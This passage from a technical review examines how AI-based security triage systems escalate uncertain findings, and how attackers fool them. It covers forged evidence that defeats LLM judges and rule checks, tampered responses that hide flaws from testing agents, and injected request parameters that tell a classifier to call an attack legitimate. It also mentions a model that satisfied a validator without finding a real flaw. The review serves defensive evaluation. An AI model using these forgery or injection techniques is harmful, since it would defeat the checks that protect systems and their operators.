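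It is unclear why removing the check would have this effect. Under the published rules, a failed check leads to "uncertain" and a repair cannot change the model's proposal, so the check should not turn a confirmation into a rejection. The check may also discard facts that contradict the model's proposal. Without it, such a fact might confirm a warning that the model had proposed rejecting. Or the model may have given different answers when it was run again. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of escalation. A better test would keep the admission check and force a yes or no whenever the check fails, but on these 48 warnings that could change only one verdict.

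The same limit applies to missed defects. On 27 warnings from another set, SATE-V, removing the admission check raised the number of real defects the system rejected from one to three. The complete system had marked one real defect as uncertain, so losing the "uncertain" verdict explains at most one of the two extra misses.

A shortage of evidence does not reliably lead to escalation, even when a rule checks the evidence. On the libtiff warnings, removing the initial code selection raised uncertain verdicts from 1 to 3, but it also raised the number of false alarms confirmed as real defects from 4 to 16. The system mostly made mistakes where it should have escalated. The uncertain verdict worked much better on SATE-V, where the same change reduced confirmed real defects from 21 to 17 and raised uncertain verdicts from 1 to 5, while the number of wrong verdicts stayed the same.

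An uncertain verdict does not always send a warning to a person. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also ran VulnSAGE on 45,440 warnings from popular open-source projects. It confirmed 1,040, which came down to 486 suspected defects once they merged warnings with the same cause. They count all the other warnings, uncertain as well as rejected, as filtered out, and present this as reducing the review workload to those 486. An uncertain verdict therefore keeps a warning from reviewers, just as a rejection does. If the 1.6% uncertain rate from the labelled warnings held here, about 730 warnings would be uncertain, and sending them to reviewers would more than double the workload.

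### When a test settles nothing

A system can also be uncertain because its test of a finding did not work. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a system that searches source code for vulnerabilities and then tries to exploit them. On eight open-source projects, program analysis and language models reduced 64,132 functions to 190 findings. A language model then wrote an exploit test for each finding and instructions for building an isolated environment to run it in. Each test was limited to 512 MB of memory and two minutes. If a test crashed or its environment failed to build, the model could try to fix the problem up to three times.

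The tests confirmed 144 findings (75.8%) and returned "inconclusive" for 24 (12.6%). Another 13 came back as "not reproduced", eight as errors and one as "blocked".

Korda and Evron list these labels without defining them. They attribute the 46 unconfirmed findings as a group mostly to complicated software dependencies and other requirements that an automatically built environment could not meet. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026), which describes a similar exploit-testing system, defines "inconclusive" as meaning that the system cannot reliably evaluate the vulnerability under the available runtime conditions. The label probably means something similar in OpenAnt.

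On that reading, "inconclusive" means that the test failed, which is little evidence about whether the vulnerability is real. The person who takes over may need to build a better test environment rather than reread the code. According to *Introducing OpenAnt*, by the tool's developer Knostic, the model can choose to run only part of a project, so a test may also fail because the model left out something the test needed. Results also differed by type of vulnerability, with the tests confirming 16 of 18 findings about path traversal and similar file-access flaws but only 2 of 6 about exhausting a system's resources.

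The escalation rate depends on which outcomes an operator sends to a person. Sending only the "inconclusive" findings gives a rate of 12.6%. Adding the errors and the blocked test, which also leave findings unresolved, raises it to 17.4%. Korda and Evron warn that a failed exploit does not prove that code is safe. An operator who took this seriously would also send the 13 "not reproduced" findings, which raises the rate to 24.2%.

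These figures don't separate real findings from harmless ones, because the study has no independent labels for the 46 unconfirmed cases. The 190 findings had also passed through several rounds of filtering, so the rate for raw scanner output could be very different.

### Using a clean rate as a baseline

The three systems escalate for different reasons: a language model finds the evidence too weak, a check finds no valid support for a verdict, or a test fails to run properly. Their escalation rates are therefore a poor measure of which system is the most cautious. *HALLMARK* (2026) found a similar difference in software that checks citations. One tool gave no verdict when its databases held no matching record, while language models gave none when they did not commit to an answer. Rewording the prompt raised one model's "uncertain" rate from 2.0% to 8.7%, with no attacker involved.

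The useful comparison is between clean and attacked versions of the same cases, with the same system and prompt. Even then, some verdicts will change by chance. When Sava and colleagues ran one model three times on the same 200 programs, the runs agreed on 91% of verdicts, and most of the disagreements involved the verdict "suspicious". A small rise in escalation after an attack could therefore be due to chance, so a good baseline needs repeated clean runs.

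Escalation rates without an attack give a rough idea of the burden of letting a system escalate to a human. That burden is already prohibitive for DeepSeek V4 Pro but very low for VulnSAGE, at least on the labelled warnings.

But a low escalation rate when nobody attacks does not show that a system would be hard to flood with escalations. An attacker might be able to write code whose relations VulnSAGE cannot resolve, or software that will not run in OpenAnt's test environment, and neither study tested this. Sava and colleagues note that instructions hidden in a program's code can manipulate language models that analyse it, but they did not test their pipeline against this. If hidden instructions changed a verdict from "malicious" straight to "benign", the escalation rate would not change.

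## Security-test verifiers and forged evidence

These rates all come from clean inputs, so they don't show what happens when an attacker writes part of the evidence. Fujiyama and Shamim measured this by running the same findings through a security-testing pipeline with and without tampering. Their experiment directly compares binary and ternary policies under attack, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw.

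The pipeline tests web interfaces in four stages. It generates test requests, has a language model judge the responses, applies fixed rules to confirm findings, and measures the results. The fixed rules determine the final verdict on a finding. Each rule checks for something the server should never do, and if the check detects it, the pipeline labels the finding "confirmed by observation". The pipeline treats a finding supported only by the language model as an opinion.

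The attacker in this study controls the body of the server's response and may choose its status code and headers. Someone could gain this control by registering as a customer on a shared service, compromising a system that feeds data to the server, or redirecting the scanner to their own machine. The attacker cannot see the random values the tester generates for each run, contact the tester's server, or change what the real server has stored.

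Fujiyama and Shamim also tried the attack over a live connection on their own machine. They served five invented responses, none of which disclosed any data, and the pipeline confirmed three of them as vulnerabilities. This shows that the attack works outside a simulation, but it doesn't measure how often a real attacker gets control of a response.

### What makes a check forgeable

Under Fujiyama and Shamim's criterion, a check is forgeable if material that the attacker controls can reach the decision and the attacker can know the value that decides it.

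An attacker can fool a check that searches the response for sensitive words, because the attacker writes the response and can guess the words. A check for a random value from the current run also reads the response, but the attacker does not know the value. A check that waits for the target to contact the tester's own server does not read the response at all. If a language model judges the response, the attacker can in principle forge evidence that fools it too.

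Nine of the pipeline's fifteen checks could be forged, and the criterion classified all fifteen correctly. That could have been hindsight, so Fujiyama and Shamim used the source code to predict whether sixteen more checks could be forged, and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the predictions before writing any attack. All sixteen predictions were correct.

They also scored each forgeable check by counting the fixed values it consults, such as listed words or status codes, and gave zero to checks that are out of reach. This score did worse than the yes-or-no criterion. One check consults no fixed values but reads attacker-controlled data, so it scores zero even though the criterion rightly classes it as forgeable. The count also doesn't reliably show how hard a check is to forge. An auditor should therefore use the criterion and treat the count only as a rough guide to how much there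 is to read.

A larger test used public templates for Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. The templates contain 12,203 checks, 95.8% of which read only what the scanned host sends back. Fujiyama and Shamim report that the criterion was 99.9% accurate on the 10,925 checks they scored. They counted 585 of these as correct by definition, because the attacker cannot write the evidence those checks use. Only the other 10,340, which were forgeable under the criterion, tested its accuracy, and they constructed a working forgery for all but 15. They built the forgeries against the checks' written specifications and did not run them against live hosts.

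### How much the attacker has to write

Fujiyama and Shamim compared fixed rules with AI judges by varying the share of the response that the attacker could write. They used 147 harmless findings that every system had handled correctly before the attack. Each system's breaking point is the share at which the rise in false confirmations reaches half its eventual size.

The original rule broke when the attacker controlled 2% of the response, and it eventually confirmed every attacked finding. Fujiyama and Shamim give a median breaking point of 50% for the eight AI judges, but this covers only the five that broke, at 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 60%. The other three never falsely confirmed more than about 3% of the findings. Judges with similar breaking points also differed widely in how many attacked findings they eventually confirmed. Llama 3.1 8B, which broke at 50%, confirmed 84% of them, while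 Qwen2.5 14B, which broke at 60%, confirmed only 22%.

The judges look much weaker against an attacker who searches for the shortest text that works. Three characters were enough to defeat the rule. Four judges were each fooled on eight or nine of twelve findings, by additions with a median length of between 20 and 79 characters. One of them was DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, whose verdicts had hardly changed in the first experiment. That experiment used a fixed list of attacks, so its results are lower bounds on what an attacker can achieve. All eight judges were fairly small models that anyone can download, with at most 16 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell access to.

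Combining the rule with judges made forgery easier. Fujiyama and Shamim built a system that confirmed a finding if either the rule or a panel of six judges did. Attackers got forged evidence past the rule alone in 97% of cases, the panel alone in 6%, and the combination in 99%. The second opinion could only add confirmations, so it gave attackers another way to get a forgery confirmed.

Better programming did not help either. Fujiyama and Shamim wrote six versions of the check for exposed data and tested each on 161 harmless responses, before and after tampering.

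| What the check looks for | Clean harmless responses confirmed | Confirmed after adding a sentence | Confirmed after adding a realistic data field | Sensitivity on observed findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensitive word anywhere | 0% | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| A sensitive word as a whole word | 1% | 88% | 88% | 56% |
| A field with a sensitive name | 0% | 0% | 80% | 23% |
| Such a field with a real value in it | 0% | 0% | 80% | 23% |
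| A value that looks like a password or key | 79% | 0% | 80% | 41% |
| The same, leaving out common harmless formats | 66% | 0% | 80% | 38% |

Ordinary sentences don't affect the checks that parse the response, but a single added field removes most of those checks' sensitivity. The results of the check for values that look like passwords barely change when an attacker adds one, because it already confirms most harmless responses. The zeros in its row count only the responses that the added sentence changed. Fujiyama and Shamim conclude that the task itself is at fault, since every version has to decide from text that the attacker wrote.

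### The hardened rule

They propose moving the deciding evidence somewhere the attacker cannot write. The pipeline already had some checks of this kind, which they call anchors. One looks for the random value from the current run, another waits for a call to the tester's server, and a third stores a value on the target and reads it back separately. Many findings have no suitable anchor, so the hardened rule confirms a finding if an anchored check succeeds or if at least two forgeable checks corroborate it. If only one forgeable check succeeds, the binary version in effect rejects the finding and the ternary version escalates it. Both versions reject it if no check succeeds.

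The forgery rates given earlier, 97% for the original rule and zero for the hardened one, come from 1,932 attacked versions of harmless findings. That is twelve times 161, the number of findings the original check had declined, so they are probably twelve variations on each of those findings and should not count as 1,932 independent cases.

How much sensitivity the hardened rule loses depends on which real findings one counts. It confirmed all five that Fujiyama and Shamim constructed by hand, one for each type of signal: two through anchored checks alone and three through corroboration. But it confirmed only 7 (18%) of the 39 findings that the pipeline had confirmed on unmodified evidence.

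They explain the drop by saying that each of the 39 findings triggers a single check. That explanation fits only 32 of them. The rule confirmed the other seven, and because anchored checks alone confirm none, those seven must have triggered at least two forgeable checks.

The paper's table comparing the hardened rule with the AI judges also gives the rule's sensitivity as 18%, supposedly on the 31 findings that every judge assessed. No whole number out of 31 comes to 18%, so the figure must come from all 39 findings, of which the rule confirmed seven. Elsewhere, Fujiyama and Shamim write that the rule confirms none of the findings in their comparison with the judges. If so, all seven confirmations are among the eight findings that not every judge assessed.

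The seven confirmations also came through the weaker part of the rule. Corroboration relies on checks that an attacker can forge one at a time, and the rule does not stop an attacker from forging two at once. The ternary version escalated 97% of the attacked findings, so each of those attacks triggered exactly one forgeable check. An attacker who knew the rule would try to trigger a second.

How hard that would be is uncertain, but another of their experiments is not reassuring. It tested a check for database attacks that required three conditions to hold at once. An attacker who could write one status code could satisfy all three on 58% of 200 findings, because the others already held. An attacker who controlled three fields could do so on all 200. Forgery never succeeded against versions of the check that required a value planted by the tester or a separate read of the server's data. Corroboration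 makes forgery harder only if the attacker has to do extra work to produce the second signal, which probably requires the two checks to use different sources of evidence.

### Binary and ternary policies compared

Fujiyama and Shamim scored seven binary and three ternary policies. The table gives outcomes for the five constructed findings and the 39 observed ones, and then results on harmless findings.

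| Policy | Constructed findings confirmed | Observed findings confirmed | Observed findings escalated | Observed findings missed | Attack success (forgery) | Clean harmless escalated | Attacked harmless escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: original rule | 5 of 5 | 39 (100%) | – | 0 | 97% | – | – |
| Binary: at least two checks | 3 of 5 | 7 (18%) | – | 32 (82%) | 0% | – | – |
| Binary: at least three checks | 0 of 5 | 0 | – | 39 (100%) | 0% | – | – |
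| Binary: an anchored check | 2 of 5 | 0 | – | 39 (100%) | 0% | – | – |
| Binary: two checks and an anchor | 0 of 5 | 0 | – | 39 (100%) | 0% | – | – |
| Binary: weighted score | 2 of 5 | 0 | – | 39 (100%) | 0% | – | – |
| Binary: hardened rule | 5 of 5 | 7 (18%) | – | 32 (82%) | 0% | – | – |
| Ternary: hardened rule | 5 of 5 | 7 (18%) | 32 (82%) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Ternary: three checks needed for corroboration | 2 of 5 | 0 | 39 (100%) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 97% |
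| Ternary: an anchored check | 2 of 5 | 0 | 39 (100%) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The study reports the 97% escalation rate under attack only for the ternary hardened rule. Using the same figure for the other two ternary policies means assuming that they also escalate any unconfirmed finding on which some check succeeds.

Every binary policy that resisted the attacks missed at least 32 of the 39 observed findings. The ternary hardened rule missed none and resisted forgery as well as its binary counterpart. Fujiyama and Shamim conclude that the third verdict removes the trade-off between sensitivity and robustness.

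The figures behind that conclusion are weaker evidence than they look, because the pipeline's own checks supplied the labels. A finding is among the 39 because a check succeeded on it, and the ternary policy either confirms or escalates every such finding, so it could not have missed any of them. The zero escalation rate on clean harmless findings also follows from the labelling, because the pipeline would have labelled a finding real if a check had succeeded on it.

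So the experiment cannot detect two kinds of mistake. If a real vulnerability triggers no check, the ternary policy rejects it and the study does not count it as real. If a harmless page contains a sensitive word, the policy escalates it and the study counts this as catching a real finding. Fujiyama and Shamim acknowledge that an ordinary service could return text that triggers the word-matching checks.

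The researchers acknowledge the problem with the labels and have prepared 50 findings for two independent experts to label, but the experts had not yet done so. In a pilot, a language model read the same material without seeing the pipeline's conclusions. It agreed with the original word-matching check on 73% of the 44 findings it could decide, leaving about 12 disagreements. A model's opinion is a poor substitute for an expert's, as they point out, but so many disagreements make it risky to treat all 39 findings as real.

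Of the measured results, only the fall in forgeries from 97% to 0% and the 97% escalation rate under attack don't depend on this labelling of real cases. Both come from a narrow sample. One application supplied 84% of the 200 findings in the main pool, and the vulnerable applications were built for teaching.

Shamim works for OmiCore, the company that develops the pipeline, and Fujiyama contributes to it as an unpaid volunteer. Both therefore have an interest in showing that the product can be repaired, although they also report nine checks in it that can be forged. A bigger problem is that they release the code only on request and may restrict the parts that implement attacks, so outsiders cannot easily try an attack aimed at two checks.

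### When the cost disappears

Hardening the original rule can lead to lost confirmations, extra escalations or both. Neither happens on clean inputs if every real finding triggers an anchored check or at least two forgeable ones, and no harmless finding triggers any check. The five constructed findings meet the condition for real findings, so the binary and ternary hardened rules give them the same verdicts as the original rule, and none needs human review. The condition is similar to the gap between clean scores in the earlier illustration, but here corroborating signals create the separation.

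When a real finding triggers only one forgeable check, the ternary rule escalates it instead of missing it, but strict sensitivity stays at 18%. In the pool of 200 unmodified findings, the rule would confirm 7 and escalate 32, so an analyst would have to look at 16% of the pool on a day without any attack.

Under attack, the extra escalations remain even if every real finding has plenty of corroboration, because an attacker can get a harmless finding into the queue by triggering one forgeable check. The only way to avoid this is to reject findings supported by just one forgeable signal, as the binary rule does, and that is safe only if real findings always have more support.

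How many of the 39 findings the organisation finally detects depends on its analysts. If an analyst recognises a real finding with probability *r*, the expected share is

(7 + 32*r*) / 39.

With *r* = 0.9, this comes to 92%, and with *r* = 0.5, it comes to 59%. To reach 95%, analysts must recognise about 94% of the escalated findings. If they dismiss everything, it falls to 18%, the same as for the binary hardened rule. On clean inputs, the original rule detects all 39, so the ternary rule can match it only if analysts recognise every escalated finding.

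If the operator no longer trusts corroboration because an attacker might trigger two checks, the safest choice in the table is the ternary policy that confirms only on an anchored check. It escalates all 39 findings, and the share detected is *r*. It makes seven fewer automatic confirmations than the hardened rule, which seems a small loss.

Nobody has measured *r* for these findings. Fujiyama and Shamim designed a study of how analysts respond to labels such as "possibly exploitable" and "confirmed", but it needed at least eight suitable pairs of findings and they had only one. The value of *r* matters because an analyst who reads the same forged response without running another test may also be fooled.

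In the earlier example, a miss costs 100, a false confirmation 10 and a review 1. At those values, with no attack, the original rule costs nothing on these 39 real findings, the ternary rule costs 32 if analysts make no mistakes, and the binary hardened rule costs 3,200. Each attacked harmless finding adds an average of 9.7 under the original rule and 0.97 under the ternary rule, assuming analysts always spot the forgery. The ternary rule therefore has the lower total cost once there are four attacked harmless findings for every 39 real ones, or 22 if analysts miss 5% of the real findings they review. An operator who rarely faces forgery and whose analysts are careless might reasonably keep the original rule.

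### Planting evidence in advance

No anchored check succeeded on any of the 39 observed findings, so the most promising improvement is to create more anchors. The evidence in this study concerns authorisation, meaning whether a user can see data that belong to someone else. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk about XBOW's security-testing agents, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) lists authorisation flaws among those that are inherently hard to validate automatically. A program can detect that the server returned a customer record, but it may not have the information to determine who was supposed to see it.

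XBOW plants a random string, called a canary, where an attacker should not be able to read it. If the testing agent brings back the string, it must have got past some protection, and ordinary code can compare the two strings without AI. For authorisation flaws, a person can put the canary in another user's private profile or in an administrator's page. XBOW's agent found a way around the access controls of Redmine, a project-management system, with the help of hand-planted canaries. Someone who can write part of a response but cannot read the private profile would not know the string, so the canary would provide an anchored check for the findings that lacked one.

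Planting canaries requires cooperation from whoever runs the target and, for this kind of flaw, manual work. Without cooperation, XBOW can still check for some flaws directly, for example by opening a link in a browser and seeing where it leads. For others, such as reading files from the server, it must use heuristics that produce more false positives. Dolan-Gavitt describes the same trade-off between errors that the hardened rule involves. To prove that an attacker can read any file, a validator can require either a request that returns one well-known file, which lets through more false findings, or a program that returns any file the validator specifies, which rejects more real ones.

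*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses planted evidence systematically. Its agents try to exploit a suspected flaw in a web application, and a separate program decides whether they succeeded. The program checks for eight effects, such as the agent obtaining a secret planted in a file or the target connecting to a listener that the agent cannot reach. When the agents judged their own success, only 42.2% of their claimed exploits were genuine, compared with 19.3% for a simpler agent with the same tools. With the separate program, precision is 100% by construction.

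That precision comes with limited coverage. Of 25 known vulnerabilities in real applications, the system proved 10 when the agents had a public description of the flaw and 4 when they had none. It cannot observe the effects of some common flaws, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. In practice, it applies a binary policy, keeping proven exploits and filtering out everything else.

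Escalating the unproven cases would raise the expected detections to (10 + 15*r*)/25, or 94% with *r* = 0.9. But escalating everything without a proof would also send analysts the false alarms. In another of Oke and colleagues' tests, roughly half of what two scanners flagged was false. Fujiyama and Shamim's policy filters cases first, escalating only if at least one check succeeds. A system based on planted evidence would need a similar filter, perhaps a forgeable check that is good enough to justify an analyst's time but not to confirm a finding.

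A canary also proves only that some protection failed, so the check still succeeds if the agent reaches the string through a different flaw. The verifier in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems' hacking abilities, therefore compares the vulnerable address with a reference after checking the canary. Oke and colleagues apply a similar test when the agent is looking for a specific flaw. An organisation that only wants to know whether its application is safe does not need this step.

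### When the scanned host is the attacker

An anchor protects against a particular adversary. The hardened rule is designed to stop an attacker who controls the response but can't see the tester's request or the address of the tester's server. The scanned host can see both, so a hostile host can copy the random value into its response and call the tester's server at any time.

Fujiyama and Shamim repeated their analysis of the Nuclei templates with this adversary. Of the 585 checks that had been out of reach, 569 became forgeable, and none of the checks they scored remained out of reach. They point out that automated triage for bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities, operates under these conditions. Someone hoping for a payment could submit a false report about a host they control.

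The third verdict, escalation to a human, does not protect against a host that forges evidence. The ternary rule confirms a finding as soon as an anchored check succeeds, so a hostile host can get a finding confirmed without human review. An operator could treat every check as forgeable and escalate whatever succeeds, but the analyst would then need evidence from somewhere other than the host, such as a copy of the software installed on a trusted machine.

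The planted secrets in Oke and colleagues' system do not solve this either, because they are meant to stop an untrusted testing agent from inventing a success. The target holds the planted secrets and can reach the listeners, so a malicious target could presumably produce the evidence itself. Dolan-Gavitt also worries mainly about the agent, and reports three occasions when a language model satisfied the validator for cross-site scripting without finding a real flaw. He considers canaries fairly robust to this, since a random string is hard to guess.

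### Hiding a real flaw

Fujiyama and Shamim attacked only harmless findings, so their results concern forgery and flooding. An attacker with the same control over the response could try to hide a real flaw, and the hardened rule looks vulnerable to this because it rejects a finding when no check succeeds. For 32 of the 39 observed findings, suppressing just one check would turn an escalation into a rejection.

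*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of evasion on AI agents that look for and report vulnerabilities. A program between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable web shop altered selected responses after the shop had processed the request. The flaw remained, and there was still at least one way to demonstrate it. The study compared 225 altered runs with 225 unaltered ones, using five language models, and counted a success only if the agent found the evidence and reported a claim that the evidence supported.

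For SQL injection, where an attacker's input runs as a database command, success across the five models fell from 44.0% to zero. The median altered run had 14 more actions than its unaltered counterpart, many of them repetitions, so the agents did not simply give up early. In 19 of the 75 altered runs the agent tried a different approach, but none of these runs recovered the proof.

The other two flaws were harder to hide. The success rate for showing that one customer could read another's shopping basket fell from 45.3% to 40.0%, and the rate for finding a password hash inside a login token fell from 84.0% to 58.7%. The difference may be largely because the program altered every response that matched its rules for SQL injection, but only the responses to the first two relevant basket requests and a single login. An agent that asked again could get the true answer about the basket or the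 token.

An escalation verdict would help against this attack only if the agents ended up unsure, and most did not. Chen, Li and colleagues ran a further 18 pairs for SQL injection with twice the time limit and sorted the reports by whether they established the flaw. Without alterations, 16 reports established it, 1 did not and 1 was uncertain. With alterations, none established it, 14 did not and 4 were uncertain. A ternary policy that escalated uncertain reports would have sent those 4 to a person and accepted the other 14, treating the shop as safe.

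## Web-request triage under evasion and flooding

A system that screens live web traffic can make those agents' mistake thousands of times a day. Kisielewicz and colleagues measured how often this happens when the attack type is missing from the system's training data, and when attackers edit their requests to avoid attention. They also measured how easily an attacker can fill the queue with harmless requests.

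### Two tiers and a missing attack family

In their pipeline, a fast tier rejects or confirms each request, or escalates it to a slow tier, which may be a program instead of a person. On a busy site, the slow tier almost has to be a program. With ten million requests a day and a benign budget of 5%, about 500,000 harmless requests reach it daily. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 10,000 analysts working eight-hour days, and even a budget of 0.1% would require about 200.

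The study measures only the fast tier, so the escalation rates below are upper limits on what the pipeline detects.

The main decision rule sets a threshold that 5% of 10,000 harmless requests exceed when scored by the fast tier. The system escalates any later request that scores above the threshold and rejects the rest. This budget rule never confirms anything, so its strict sensitivity is zero and every detection depends on the slow tier.

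The harmless traffic comes from people browsing 692 real websites. Kisielewicz and colleagues made the attacks by taking public attack strings and substituting each one for a single value in a real request. The original collection sends every string in the same bare request, so a classifier could identify those requests perfectly without using the strings. After the substitution, the same classifier did no better than chance.

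The strings fall into seven families, including path traversal, which asks a server for files outside the folder it is meant to serve, and Log4Shell, a flaw made public in 2021 in a widely used logging library. For each test, the researchers excluded one family from the data used to train the system, convert its scores into probabilities, and set its thresholds, then tested the system on that family. This simulates an operator facing a new kind of attack before anyone has updated the system.

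The researchers compared several fast tiers. ModernBERT is a small language model they trained on the known families, and the n-gram model is a simpler statistical model of short character sequences. Jev, from TypeSafe, and Clef, from Cloudflare, are "decision models", which answer a question with a probability instead of writing text. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) advertises Clef for high-speed classification. The researchers used Jev, Clef and Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model from 2024, without further training. The OWASP Core Rule Set is a free collection of hand-written firewall rules.

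The table shows the percentage of requests each fast tier escalated at a 5% budget, for four of the held-out families and for harmless traffic.

| Fast tier | Cross-site scripting | Path traversal | Command execution | Log4Shell | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 5.2 |
| Clef | 100 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 82 | 89 | 85 | 4.9 |
| ModernBERT | 98 | 56 | 98 | 82 | 5.1 |
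| n-gram model | 88 | 3 | 86 | 36 | 4.6 |
| Rule set | 100 | 86 | 95 | 100 | 5.0 |

Jev and Clef escalated at least 97.6% of every one of the seven families.

### Confident misses

ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of path traversal attacks when traversal was among its training families, but only 55.4% of the same requests when traversal was held out of training. The n-gram model's escalation rate fell from 97.3% to 2.1%.

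ModernBERT was highly confident that many of the attacks it missed were harmless. Over 10 training runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of held-out traversal attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks. That 5% assumes equal amounts of attack and harmless traffic, and with one attack per thousand requests it corresponds to about 0.005%.

The conversion from scores to probabilities explains much of this. The system learns it from known attacks, which mostly score very high, and from harmless requests, which mostly score low. A new kind of attack may get a middling score, where there were hardly any known attacks, so the conversion gives it a low probability of being an attack even if it scores above most harmless traffic. The budget rule uses only the order of the scores, so it can still escalate some of these attacks. In ModernBERT's three main runs, 9% to 14% of the held-out traversal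 attacks had a probability below 0.05 but still ranked high enough for escalation.

The 10 runs used identical data and settings and differed only in their random starting point or in small variations in the hardware's arithmetic. Each run escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from known families, but the share of traversal attacks escalated ranged from 50% to 81%. An operator who tested only on known attacks could not tell a good run from a bad one. Averaging all the runs' probabilities helped only partly, since the average was still below 0.05 for 38% of traversal attacks.

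A fast tier can have a low rate of confident misses and still perform poorly. As published, Laya, a small open decision model, gave no traversal attack a probability below 0.05, but it could hardly tell attacks from harmless requests and escalated only 7% of traversal attacks. Training it on the known families raised the escalation rate to 32%, but it then gave 76% of traversal attacks a probability below 0.05.

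The researchers also tested two other signs of uncertainty. First, they asked each decision model four versions of the question and also escalated requests on which its answers disagreed. At the same 5% budget, this caught fewer attacks than using the probability alone for all six models. Clef caught 8 new attacks but missed 79 that the probability alone had caught, because escalating on disagreement used part of the budget on the wrong requests. Measuring how far a request was from anything in the training data worked better. It raised the share of traversal attacks escalated by ModernBERT's best run from 81% to 87%.

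### What Jev and Clef may have seen before

The comparison with Jev and Clef is less fair than it appears in the table. Holding out an attack family cannot change their decisions under the budget rule, because neither was trained on this data and the threshold depends only on harmless requests. The attack strings are public, and neither company fully documents its training data. The 97.6% therefore measures how these models handle attacks that are missing from the operator's data but may have been in the models' training data.

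Kisielewicz and colleagues tried to get around this with exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. Jev escalated 98% of them and Clef 97%. But these requests came from a scanner's templates and look unlike ordinary browsing. When the researchers replaced the attack in 62 of the requests with a legitimate value, making them harmless, Jev still escalated 37% of them and Clef 27%. Jev and Clef therefore owe part of their success on the exploits to how the requests look.

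Only nine exploits were for vulnerabilities published after Jev's release. Jev escalated all nine, which is consistent with a true escalation rate as low as 66%. Clef escalated four of the five published after its own release. All nine exploits belong to familiar types of attack, so nobody yet knows how either model would treat a new type.

A version of the rule set from June 2021, six months before Log4Shell became public, offers a cleaner test. With its default settings, it blocked every Log4Shell request that carried the attack in a parameter, because an older, more general rule happened to match. It blocked 2% of the same attacks when they arrived in other parts of the request, which that rule does not inspect.

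Escalation also depends on how a model scores harmless traffic. On an older benchmark with synthetic requests, Jev gave 91.8% of the harmless ones a probability above 0.5, compared with 0.6% of the real browsing traffic. These high scores left little room in the budget, and Jev escalated only 10% of one held-out family, while ModernBERT escalated at least 82.9% of every family. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which tested such models on six datasets, likewise concludes that operators should validate them on each task before relying on their probabilities.

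### The conformal rule and its guarantee

The budget rule limits how many harmless requests the system escalates but gives no guarantee about attacks. Conformal methods, which set thresholds from the ranks of earlier cases, can limit the share of attacks that the system dismisses as harmless. The conformal rule in this study uses two thresholds. At most 5% of the known attacks in the calibration data score below the attack threshold, and about 1% of harmless requests score above the harmless threshold. The system dismisses a request as harmless if it scores below both thresholds, confirms it as an attack if it scores above both, and escalates anything in between.

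Escalating a request that falls between the attack and harmless thresholds makes sense whichever threshold is lower. If the attack threshold is lower, the request could plausibly belong to either class, and if the harmless threshold is lower, it looks unusual for both.

Suppose the calibration data contain 999 known attacks and the attack threshold is the 50th lowest of their scores. If the next attack is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is.

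This argument requires the old and new attacks to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. An attack family absent from the calibration data breaks this assumption, even if that data includes many other families. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which concerns prompts designed to defeat an AI model's safeguards, describes a method with a guarantee for several sources at once, but the guarantee covers only those sources and mixtures of them.

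| Fast tier | Known attacks rejected | Held-out traversal rejected | Held-out Log4Shell rejected | Harmless escalated or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.3% | 2% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Clef | 3.5% | 9% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 9% | 8% | 16.6% |
| ModernBERT | 1.2% | 65% | 43% | 0.9% |
| n-gram model | 4.7% | 90% | 80% | 6.7% |

All five systems stayed within the promised 5% limit on rejections for known attacks, but ModernBERT rejected 65% of held-out traversal, 13 times the limit. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies these methods to a quite different problem, proves that a conformal guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance between the old and new cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. The limit on rejections therefore becomes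 5% plus the distance, which must be at least 60 percentage points here. An operator can't calculate the distance in advance, because that requires examples of the new attack family.

ModernBERT's low rate on known attacks also hides the problem. Its harmless threshold is the lower of the two, so that threshold alone determines which requests the rule rejects. These are exactly the requests that a 1% budget would leave unescalated, and the calibration attacks affect only which of the remaining requests the rule confirms. The same is true of Jev.

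Attackers who change a request can also break the guarantee. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) found that a threshold set on clean network traffic no longer gave the promised coverage once the traffic had changed. Its strongest remedy was to use only features that the attacker cannot influence, directly or through other features. No attack it tested then had any effect, but accuracy on clean traffic fell by seven to fourteen points. These results come from one benchmark. The remedy resembles the anchored checks in the hardened rule, but it is hard to apply to a web request because the attacker writes nearly all of it.

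Unlike the budget rule, the conformal rule can confirm a request as an attack without review, which works badly when attacks are rare. Kisielewicz and colleagues project the traversal results onto a site with ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them attacks from a held-out family. With Jev, the rule would dismiss 248 attacks as harmless, send 60,507 requests to the slow tier and wrongly confirm 30,969 harmless requests. Even if it confirmed all the remaining attacks, about three quarters of its confirmations would be false. With ModernBERT, it would wrongly confirm only 2,664 harmless requests but dismiss 6,509 attacks.

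### Edited requests

To test deliberate evasion, the researchers applied five fixed edits to 704 held-out attacks and 300 harmless requests:

- **Claim:** a new parameter says that the request is routine and harmless.
- **Instruction:** a new parameter tells the classifier to call the request legitimate.
- **Claim in value:** the same claim appears at the end of an existing value.
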